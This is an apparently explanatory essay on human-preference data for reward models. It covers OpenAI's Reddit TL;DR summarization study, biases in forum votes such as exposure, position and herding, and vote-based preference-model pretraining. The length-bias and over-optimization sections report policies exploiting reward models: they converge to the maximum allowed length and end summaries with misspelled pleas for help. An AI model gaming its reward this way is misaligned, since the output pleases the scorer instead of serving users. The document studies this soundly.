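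Labelers were told to look for a summary that gives the essence of the post, is clear and accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, and is concise and similar in style, with more weight on the qualities earlier in this list. One difficult case was a post about a woman whose mother had left her and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses, but it mentioned her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. When labelers rated qualities separately, a model's overall score also closely followed its coverage, or how much of the post's important information its summaries contained.

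### Which summaries the labelers compared

The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, then sent labelers summaries from newer models. Some summaries came from supervised models, which imitate the posters' summaries. Others came from models they had optimized against an earlier reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-N" sampling, which generates N summaries (here 8 to 512) and keeps the one with the highest score.

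The researchers' list of sources for their final reward models can be grouped as follows:

| Summaries in the pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poster's summary and a supervised model's | 21,484 | 33% |
| Two from supervised models | 19,166 | 30% |
| Two from optimized models | 12,750 | 20% |
| Poster's summary and an optimized model's | 6,758 | 10% |
| One from a supervised and one from an optimized model | 4,551 | 7% |

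The counts add up to 64,709, which is 123 fewer than the published total. Posters' summaries appear in 44% of the comparisons, partly because most batches included some pairs of a poster's summary and a supervised model's to check whether the labelers' standards were drifting. Summaries from policies trained by reinforcement learning appear in only 23%, and none came from the final policies. For the final policies, the researchers had to rely on the KL penalty and on the reward model generalizing to slightly unfamiliar text.

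The mixture makes any single accuracy figure hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model judged 51% of the pairs correctly in one validation batch and 77% in another. The dataset's size is also confusing. In the reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer had trouble working out how many judgments there were. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 comparisons from the public release, rather than 64,832. The difference probably comes from later batches, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as mainly for evaluation.

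### How often people agreed

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the gap doesn't show that labelers understood the task better than researchers did. The labelers' agreement with researchers suggests that the close supervision worked. It was about halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement, while Ziegler and colleagues' agreement with their labelers in 2019 was at best just over a quarter of the way.

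The researchers estimated that labelers would agree with them on 73% of the pairs in the training set. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, to about 85% on the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Discarding uncertain labels made the reward model less accurate, and discarding the work of labelers who often disagreed with the researchers did not help. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for doubling the model's size.

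The new policies did not learn to copy the posts. The researchers measured copying by the share of a summary's neighboring word pairs that appear in the same order in the post. It was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, 49% for the supervised model of the same size and 61% for the model before either kind of training. Better labels may be part of the reason, but every policy started from a model that had learned to imitate posters, and in 2019 that starting point had already prevented most copying. The researchers also changed the size of the models and the timing of data collection. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether they had tested their belief that collecting labels in batches was better than collecting them during training, but the paper contains no such test.

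### Better than the posters

In the main evaluation, labelers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time. Labelers also rated 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries.

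These win rates depend partly on how well Reddit users summarize their own posts. The supervised models were trained to imitate those summaries, and even a perfect imitator would win only half the time. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that beating references of varying quality does not make a model superhuman. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the same labelers had apparently supplied the training data and judged the results. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on people's choices suits those people better than a model trained without them. Nostalgebraist also wanted to know how a supervised model would do if it were trained on better reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison and say that collecting an equivalent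 amount of high-quality human summaries would have cost too much.

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues partly answers the objection about the labelers, because it used a language model, GPT-3.5, to judge the summaries instead. GPT-3.5 chose the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy over the posters' own nearly 80% of the time. However, the policy was still trained on the original labels.

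### How much of the gain was length?

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI, the policies "converged to the longest allowable length", which was 48 tokens. The preference looks small in the training data, where Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones, but reinforcement learning can exploit a small, consistent preference. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training code enforced the limit by giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not end within it. OpenAI had used the same limit to select the posts, so that decision largely determined how long the policies' summaries would be.

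To estimate how much length contributed, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It predicts which of two summaries a labeler will prefer from the models that wrote them and the ratio of their lengths. One way to write it is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b × log(length of A / length of B))

Here s_A and s_B estimate how good the two models are apart from length, and b is the effect of length. If the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only the difference between the models remains, so the regression can estimate how often labelers would have preferred each model at equal lengths.

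This correction for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the posters' summaries from about 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, that is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length explains roughly a quarter of the policy's advantage over the posters. It also explains about a third of the gap between this policy and the supervised model of the same size.

The correction assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model wrote the summary. The researchers' results on news suggest otherwise, since 100 more characters went with a quality gain of 0.14 points for the reference summaries and 1.28 points for the smaller policy. A simpler check that avoids this assumption supports the main result. When the researchers grouped the Reddit summaries by length, the larger policy beat the supervised model at every length. Whether to remove all of the length effect is also debatable.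 *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people may like longer summaries because they contain more detail and evidence.

However, some of the effect was clearly a fault. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 89% of the time, the same rate as human judges. When an edit made a summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the judges.

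Length accounted for much more of the improvement on other datasets. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared outputs of similar length before and after reinforcement learning on three preference datasets, and only 2% to 53% of the increase in reward remained. They measured reward rather than human preference, so their figures are not directly comparable with the one-third on TL;DR. But the 48-token limit probably reduced the effect of length on TL;DR, since it left the policies little room to write longer summaries. On one of the other datasets, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

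Some reward models still show length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and the scores of several open reward models, including some that developers had trained to avoid this bias. Researchers also still use the TL;DR setup. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tests a new method on TL;DR with a limit of 50 tokens and compares the results with the posters' summaries.

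### Requests for advice

The subject of the posts also seems to have influenced the reward model. Most of the posts come from forums where people ask for advice, and labelers had instructions to prefer summaries that serve the same purpose as the post, so a summary that ends with a question often deserves to win. To test how the reward models score a question that doesn't belong, the researchers took posters' summaries from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for help, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, and the larger one preferred it 26% of the time.

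The same tendency becomes extreme when a policy is optimized too strongly. The researchers published eight summaries from such a policy, and all of them end with a misspelled plea for help. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The original poster had asked whether 28 was too old to start. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, an over-optimized policy ran its words together without spaces, and their example also ends by asking for opinions and advice. The use of posts from advice forums plausibly explains these endings, but neither group tested whether a wider range of posts would have prevented them.

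### Why the researchers did not train on news

Stiennon and colleagues chose TL;DR over CNN/Daily Mail because copying the start of a news article makes a good summary, while copying the opening sentences or title of a Reddit post works badly. On CNN/Daily Mail, labelers gave lead-3 summaries, which are just an article's first three sentences, an average of 6.23 out of 7, and gave the reference summaries only 5.54. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, but their estimated score after correcting for length was still 5.68.

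The researchers examined 143 comparisons between lead-3 and the references to check whether this was another labeling mistake. Labelers had scored lead-3 at least 3 points higher in 20 of them, and the reference at least 3 points higher in only 7. Of the 20 references that lost badly, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information that wasn't in it, so at least three did both. Excluding these 20 cases would have raised the references' score relative to lead-3 by about 0.5 points, most of the original gap.

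Both faults arise because news sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the corpus leaves headlines out. For example, the reference for an article about a football player's suspension says that his club, Newcastle, is 13th in the league, which the article never mentions. The labeler wrote "13th??" and complained that the summary did not properly explain the match or the result.

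The researchers looked closely only at the worst losses, so their check does not measure how common these faults are in ordinary references. But labelers had good reasons for their choices in those cases, which mattered most. Some highlights contain facts that appear nowhere in the article, so the shortened articles in the 2019 experiments cannot fully explain why labelers disliked the highlights.

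Later evidence also suggests that the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries are weak. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had three workers rate each summary of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The references scored 3.20 out of 5 for coherence, below most of the 18 model setups, and workers judged 84% of them faithful to the article. Summaries from an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 4.15 for coherence, and workers judged 99% of them faithful. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the original references with summaries written by language models.

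### From Reddit to news

Two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, so the policies might have learned to summarize only that subject. The researchers raised this concern and addressed it by running the Reddit-trained policies on CNN/Daily Mail without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
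|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries (the highlights) | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model without summarization training | 142 | 4.60 |
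| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on posters' summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The two Reddit models are the same size and were trained on the same kind of posts, but the one trained with feedback scored 0.84 points higher. The model that only imitated posters did no better on news than the model without summarization training. The policy trained on comparisons evidently learned something about summaries that also applies outside relationship advice.

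OpenAI said that, after controlling for length, labelers rated the policy's summaries higher than the references. That result depends on the method of correction. The policy's scores were 0.87 points higher for each additional 100 characters, which predicts a score of about 6.5 if its summaries were as long as the references. But summaries of that length would be more than four standard deviations longer than the policy's average, far outside the range of the data. Adjusting the references to the policy's length instead, at their own rate of 0.14 points per 100 characters, gives them a predicted score of about 5.35, slightly above the policy's 5.25. The safer conclusion is that the two are nearly tied at equal length.

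The test was also easier than one on a completely new subject would have been, because all the models had read news during their initial training, as Shah pointed out in the LessWrong discussion. The raters also came from the same pool of labelers and used nearly the same criteria. The test was a weak measure of summarizing skill, since the first three sentences of an article (lead-3) beat every model. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this meant that the models were ineffective on news or that the dataset was unsuitable for research. Another concluded that training on news was still necessary.

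The reward model's own transfer to news is harder to judge. On pairs of news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model, but the detailed results give 64.8% and list 62.4% for a rule that always picks the longer summary, so the main text's figure probably comes from the wrong column. On news, the length rule was only about four points behind the larger reward model, whereas on Reddit it was barely better than chance.

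The difference was much larger for pairs of news summaries that at least three labelers had judged. The reward model agreed with the majority of labelers 80% of the time, and the length rule only 57.5%. These figures come from few pairs, with standard errors of 6 to 8 points, but they suggest that the reward model judged news summaries by more than their length.

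## What does an upvote measure?

OpenAI's paid labelers read both summaries of a post and answered a question the researchers had written. Readers of Reddit and Stack Exchange vote when they feel like it, on whatever they happen to see, and without giving a reason. The forum displays a score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. That score depends on what readers thought of the text, but also on how many people saw it, where it appeared on the page, and how earlier readers had voted.

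### Views and votes

An answer's score is roughly the number of people who saw it multiplied by its net upvote rate, which is the share of viewers who voted it up minus the share who voted it down. Suppose someone answers a question within minutes and 1,000 people see the answer. If its net upvote rate is 5%, it scores 50. A better answer arrives the next day, when most readers have moved on. Only 200 people see it, so it scores 30 even though its net upvote rate is 15%. A researcher who turns the two scores into a preference pair would mark the early answer as better.

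Researchers can rarely correct for this by dividing votes by views, because they know only the votes. Stoddard (2015) points out in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* that an article with five votes may have had five viewers or 500. Glenski and Weninger (2016) write in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that many Reddit comments are never read, because popular posts attract thousands of comments and Reddit shows only the top 200 by default.

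Reposts show how far scores can differ for the same content. Stoddard looked at videos that became popular on the forum r/videos in 2012 and had more than a million views on YouTube. Only 59% of them became popular the first time someone submitted them, and the rest had failed at least once before.

### Who votes, and for what

Most people who read a forum seldom vote. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of clicks and page loads. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they had opened neither the post nor its comments, so they were judging little more than a headline. This is less of a problem for votes on comments, which Reddit normally displays in full.

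Reddit votes also come from a user base that is disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, according to Stanford's description of its Human Preferences dataset. The description includes a warning that the higher-scoring comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no source. A reader may upvote a comment because it is useful, is funny, agrees with the reader's politics or came quickly, and each vote adds one point whatever the reason. The mix of motives depends on the forum; r/askhistorians, for example, has strict moderators and a norm of citing sources.

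Response counts can even be misleading about whether people approve. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached about a million users. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and link clicks by 15–43% compared with no comments. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to the organization. Reddit partly avoids this problem because downvotes distinguish disapproval from approval. But Reddit discourages people from downvoting posts that are merely unconvincing, and the great majority of its votes are upvotes.

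Votes on Stack Exchange have a narrower purpose, which is to bring accurate and helpful answers to the top. Users must earn some reputation before they can vote. But the site also displays each author's reputation points and badges beside the answer. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) estimated how much these signals affect votes. Good authors tend to earn badges and write good answers, so a correlation between badges and votes doesn't show that the badges themselves attract votes. To separate the two, they used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on an outside factor that changes the signal but affects votes in no other way. They concluded that an author's gold badges raise an answer's score, and that ordinary regression underestimates the effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The method's main assumption cannot be checked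 from the data, so these factors are less certain than the direction of the effect.

### Where a text stands on the page

Readers pay most attention to the top of a list. In the Reddit logs, users were about four times as likely to interact with the first post as with the tenth. Better texts also tend to rise, so to isolate the effect of position, researchers look for cases in which something other than quality decided the order.

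One such case comes from Hacker News, a technology news site. Stoddard selected articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether an article started on the first page or a later one depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those on the third.

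A rule change on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, allowed a similar comparison. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and afterwards it listed them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. When the older of two tied answers always came first, it was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% under the old rule and 35% under the new one, which implies about 25% when it came second. The old rule therefore gave early answers an advantage unrelated to their text. The 35% also fits the exposure example above, because a newer answer with the same score has usually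 reached it in less time and is probably the better of the two.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with made-up scores. They showed about 500 online workers real questions about English, each with two or eight real answers in random order, and asked them to choose the best answer. Some workers also saw a random number beside each answer, with the highest at the top, and were told that it counted earlier choices. These workers chose the upper of two answers 58% of the time, and one of the upper four of eight 68% of the time. After accounting for position, the researchers detected no effect from the size of the number. On real Stack Exchange questions with two answers, the top answer's share of the votes was almost the same as in the experiment, where the order was random. With eight answers, real voters favored the top one more strongly than the workers did, so quality may have had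 more influence on those votes.

In a smaller experiment, however, neither an answer's position nor its score significantly changed how helpful people found it. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) had 91 people rate code in a simulated Stack Overflow. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also had to rate the code they were shown, whereas an ordinary visitor can stop reading after the first answer. If that difference explains the result, position matters mainly because it affects which answers people read.

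### One vote at random

Herding is the tendency to follow earlier votes. To measure it, researchers have to add votes themselves, since a text with many early upvotes may simply be good. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site they could not name. Over five months, they gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site sorted comments by time, so an extra vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's position.

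The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received the extra upvote, MIT News reports, and such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. An extra downvote led some readers to add their own and others to correct it with an upvote, and the two responses canceled out. The result for downvotes is less certain, because only 1,942 comments received one, while 4,049 received an upvote, according to Observatório da Imprensa. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news. Taylor, one of the three researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the extra votes made people more likely to vote at all, but did not seem to attract a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from readers changing their opinions.

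On Reddit, a vote changes a text's position as well as its displayed score. Stoddard gives the formula that ranked posts within a forum in 2014:

rank value = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

Because of the logarithm, going from a score of 1 to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so the first few votes have an outsized effect. Glenski and Weninger tested the effect of early votes between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked a new post and, at random, upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. It did the same with comments and recorded the scores four days later, excluding its own vote.

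| | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Default order | Time | Score and age | Share of upvotes, among replies to the same text |
| Average final score after one added upvote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No significant change |
| Average final score after one added downvote | No significant change | 5% lower | 37% lower |

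An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely than an untreated one to reach a score of 2,000. A few posts with huge scores dominate average scores, but rank-based tests, which are much less sensitive to these outliers, confirmed both effects on posts.

The results for Reddit comments need more caution. The program was supposed to put a third of the comments in each group, but the data contain 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untreated ones, a gap far too large to be chance. If some comments dropped out, and they differed from the rest, the groups are not comparable. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single early downvote may have pushed some comments out of the 200 that Reddit displays, which would be an effect of exposure more than of herding. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, which counts the downvoted group twice.)

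### The accepted answer

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Acceptance reflects the judgment of one person, who knows whether the answer solved the problem but did not know the solution when they asked. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) cites earlier research showing that the accepted answer is often the fastest of several good-enough answers.

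On Stack Exchange, an answer's score is only weakly correlated with whether the asker accepts it. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) studied 250 Stack Exchange communities, and an earlier version of the paper puts the correlation at 0.1 to 0.2. Simple cues such as an answer's place on the page predicted askers' choices better than they predicted voters', which suggests that askers relied on those cues more. Researchers had often used accepted answers as the gold standard for quality, and this finding casts doubt on that practice.

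The two signals also affect each other. Voters already tended to favor the answer the asker would later accept, and they favored it even more once it was marked as accepted, especially when there were many answers to choose from. Part of an accepted answer's score may therefore reflect the asker's opinion.

### How well do scores match preferences?

Stoddard tried to remove the distortions statistically, using about two weeks of data from Hacker News and five Reddit forums. The model assumes that the votes an article receives in ten minutes depend on four things:

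expected votes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

Position is how much attention that place on the page gets, quality is the article's own appeal, and a and b are the effects of age and of the displayed score. For two of the forums, Stoddard left out the last term because it gave implausible results. Fitting the model to many articles as they move up and down the page gives an estimate of the score each would have received if the same number of people had seen every article.

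The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Stoddard concluded that popularity reflects quality more closely than earlier experiments had suggested. But the analysis covers only articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in those weeks, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The quality estimates also come from the same votes as the scores, so the two can agree even if neither matches how readers would judge the articles independently.

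Three years later, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test. For *GuessTheKarma*, they built an online game that showed players two pictures from the same Reddit forum, without their scores, and asked which they preferred. They collected 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair. Most players preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one picture was in the top 5% of its forum and the other in the bottom half, the figure rose to nearly 90%, though there were few such pairs. Most pairs had much closer scores, and score differences within the top quarter were a poor guide to players' preferences.

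Taste in pictures varies, and players often disagreed, so the game's results may not apply to answers to practical questions. Still, the game suggests that a very large gap in scores usually reflects a real preference, while a small one may reflect only timing and luck.

### Random errors and systematic ones

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and accidents flip a share e of all labels. A then wins in the data with probability

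(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.90 and e = 0.3, this gives 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 0.66. A preference of 0.60 would appear as 0.54, and an even split would stay at 0.50. The preferences look weaker, but as long as e is below one half, A still comes out ahead whenever people prefer it. For the 0.90 preference, the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. More data can make up for this, but detecting the weaker preference takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about six times as many here.

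More data does not correct the order in the exposure example. With ten times as many visitors, the early answer scores 500 and the later one 300, and the larger gap makes the wrong order look more reliable.

Herding can have the same result. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to choose between two answers to questions with known solutions, such as the number of dots in a picture. The order was random, and workers chose the first answer 52% of the time. When the researchers falsely labeled it "most popular", the share rose to 59%. This could mean that 18% of people chose the first answer whatever it was, while the other 82% judged on merit and so split evenly, on average, between the two positions.

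Now suppose that 60% of those who judge on merit prefer the better answer, but the worse one gets the first few votes and moves to the top. It then receives 18% of the votes because of its position, plus 40% of the remaining 82%, for a total of 51%, so it keeps its lead however many people vote. If 65% preferred the better answer, the worse one would get only 47% and eventually lose its place. Popularity rankings can therefore correct an early mistake when the difference in quality is large, but can preserve it when the difference is small. The experiment used questions with simple numerical answers, so the threshold would differ on a real forum.

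A reward model learns from many discussions, so the harm from these errors depends on whether they are related to the text of the answers. If chance alone decided which answers got the early votes, the errors would favor different kinds of answers in different discussions and would mostly act like randomly flipped labels. But answers that appear within minutes are probably shorter and less carefully researched than later ones. A reward model trained on raw scores could learn to prefer such answers, and adding more pairs from the same forum would strengthen the preference.

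Even a small bias in the labels can matter if it is consistent. Flipping 1% of labels at random would lower a 90% preference only to 89.2%, but *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% of data biased toward particular formats, such as lists, significantly changed a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes how models similarly exaggerate features such as length, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. Neither paper studied forum votes, but both concern the kind of error that exposure could introduce.

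Researchers can reduce the effect of exposure by accounting for posting times, as Stanford's team did for Stanford Human Preferences. Herding is harder to remove. The team acknowledges in its description of the dataset that the labels may differ from what readers would choose if they couldn't see the score, and thanks Stoddard for pointing this out.

### The case for votes

Votes still have some advantages over paid labels. Stack Overflow alone has more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, while OpenAI's labelers produced about 65,000 comparisons. The questions come from people who wanted an answer, and cover problems that a researcher writing prompts would be unlikely to think of. Many voters also know the subject. A programmer can run the code in an answer to see whether it works, which a labeler without that training could not easily do.

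A score also combines many people's opinions, whereas OpenAI usually paid for one label per pair. If each of five people picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right 84% of the time. Forum voters are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but a hundred upvotes still reflect far more opinions than one label. Votes are so plentiful that a researcher can discard all the pairs with similar scores, where timing and luck matter most, and still have more comparisons than a labeling budget would buy.

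## Can votes prepare a model to learn human preferences?

Votes are a flawed record of which answer is better, but they may be good enough for a reward model's initial training. The model could first train on millions of pairs of answers ranked by votes to learn what kinds of differences readers notice, then on a few thousand careful human comparisons to learn the researchers' own standard. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2021, and a team from Alibaba and Fudan University repeated it on a larger scale in 2025.

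### Ranking replies by Reddit feedback

Microsoft researchers had already trained models on Reddit feedback because chatbots of the time often gave relevant but dull replies. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DialogRPT, a set of models that rank possible replies by the feedback they would get on Reddit. One model predicts which reply will have the higher score, another which will get more direct replies, and a third which will start the longer exchange. For the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the score model gives "Me too!" 0.17 out of 1 and the offer of a free textbook 0.61.

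Gao and colleagues controlled for differences in exposure more carefully than Anthropic would a year later. They compared only replies to the same comment posted within an hour of each other. They also required a minimum gap in feedback, and never treated a reply with more downvotes than upvotes as the better one. These rules reduce the advantage of early replies but don't remove it, because an hour is a long time in a busy thread. The training set has 133 million pairs from 2011 and 2012. Feedback determines which reply ranks higher in about two-thirds of them, and the rest pair a real reply with a random or machine-written one.

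The score model picked the higher-scoring reply in 68% of pairs from 2013 discussions. A rule based on length did so in 53% of pairs, and one based on the average feedback for each word did so in 57%. Votes therefore depend on more in the text than its length and vocabulary.

Predicting what people prefer was harder. The researchers showed 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to five judges each and asked which reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the three feedback models matched the judges on 62.9% of pairs. Accuracy rose to 79.2% when the researchers multiplied this combination by the output of another model, which estimates how likely it is that a human wrote the reply. They did not report how well this human-likeness model does alone, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed. The developers of the chatbot *Proto* (2021) kept only DialogRPT's human-likeness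 model for choosing between replies.

### Three sources of pairs

Askell and colleagues used votes in an extra training stage they called preference model pre-training, or PMP, though they did not expect votes to match the judgments they wanted. PMP comes after a language model's ordinary training and before fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of pairs that reflect those judgments. They tested PMP on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

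Their largest source was Stack Exchange, where they gave each answer a level:

level = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. For example, an accepted answer with 10 upvotes has log₂(11) ≈ 3.46, which rounds to 3, and acceptance raises its score to 4. An answer with 14 upvotes that the asker did not accept has log₂(15) ≈ 3.91, which also gives a score of 4 after rounding. Because their scores are equal, the researchers would not have paired these answers. They took two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions without such a pair, which left 5.8 million training pairs.

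The logarithm makes acceptance worth about as much as doubling the votes. The rule treats all unaccepted answers with 11 to 21 upvotes as equal, while an answer with one upvote beats an answer with none. This removes many near-ties between popular answers but few between obscure ones, where a single reader can decide the order. The rule also doesn't correct for timing, so an early answer with 50 votes (level 6) beats a better, later one with 30 (level 5).

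For Reddit, the researchers used a simpler rule. They compared two comment threads that were under the same post and differed only in the last comment, and marked the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They required no minimum gap in upvotes and did not account for when each comment was posted. They removed comments by bots and used only 50 forums they considered high-quality, which gave 1.1 million training pairs.

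The researchers left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behavior, because it overlaps with one of their fine-tuning datasets. But they kept r/relationship_advice, r/tifu and r/personalfinance, which supplied about 16% of the posts in another of those datasets, OpenAI's TL;DR data. Some models may therefore have seen a few of the same posts twice, with comments in the first stage of training and summaries in fine-tuning.

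The third source, Wikipedia, supplies edits instead of votes. Editors who undo a change often note that they suspected vandalism, meaning that someone had made the page misleading, false or irrelevant. The researchers extracted each affected section before and after the repair and marked the repaired version as better, which gave 1.4 million training pairs. Each label reflects one editor's decision, but the difference in quality is usually much clearer than between two forum answers. Stack Exchange supplies about 70% of the pairs in the combined dataset, which the researchers called the Mix.

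### From better and worse to good and bad

Askell and colleagues found that the pairs prepared a model better after a small change. Suppose answer A has a higher level than answer B. Ordinary training teaches the model to score A above B. The researchers instead made two new pairs, each containing the same answer twice with different tags:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B"

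They called this "binarization". If d(X) is the score of text X with the tag GOOD minus its score with the tag BAD, the Bradley–Terry losses for the two pairs are −log σ(d(A)) and −log σ(−d(B)). Neither pair compares A with B, so the model learns to classify single texts, and d(X) estimates the log-odds that a text like X was the better one of its original pair. If such texts were better three times out of four, d(X) should be about 1.1.

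With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, models trained on the good/bad pairs were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the original pairs. With 5,000, the advantage was 2 points. These figures compare two versions of PMP, so they don't measure the benefit of using PMP over skipping it. The results also varied widely between fine-tuning datasets.

The result surprised some of the researchers, because a reward model's job is to rank texts. They suggested that training on ranked pairs teaches the model a detailed ranking based on votes. If the fine-tuning data ranks texts differently, the model would first have to "unscramble" what it has learned. Training it to label texts as good or bad could teach it to recognize the same features without committing it to a ranking.

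The researchers tested the idea on artificial data with no language in it. They put 676 symbols, the two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ, in a random order that the models had to learn in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, some models trained on versions of this ranking in which the researchers had swapped 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols. Another model learned only which symbols were in the top half of the correct ranking. The more swaps a ranking contained, the more fine-tuning data the models needed, and models trained on heavily scrambled rankings did worse than models with no preparation. The model that learned only the top half did about as well as one trained on a moderately scrambled ranking.

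This shows that a conflicting ranking can do harm, but it is weaker evidence for the good/bad format. The good/bad labels came from the correct ranking, while the rankings they were compared with contained errors. Data made from votes has errors in both formats. A fairer test would have made good/bad labels from each scrambled ranking and compared the two formats. After 640 swaps, most symbols would have moved, so many of the good/bad labels would have been wrong too.

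### Why the preference loss was not enough

PMP also needed a second training objective. When Askell and colleagues trained models on the Reddit pairs with the preference loss alone, the models learned faster from the first few fine-tuning examples, but then fell behind models that had skipped PMP. The researchers fixed this by making the model also predict the better text of each pair word by word, as in ordinary language-model training:

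total loss = preference loss + language-modeling loss on the better text

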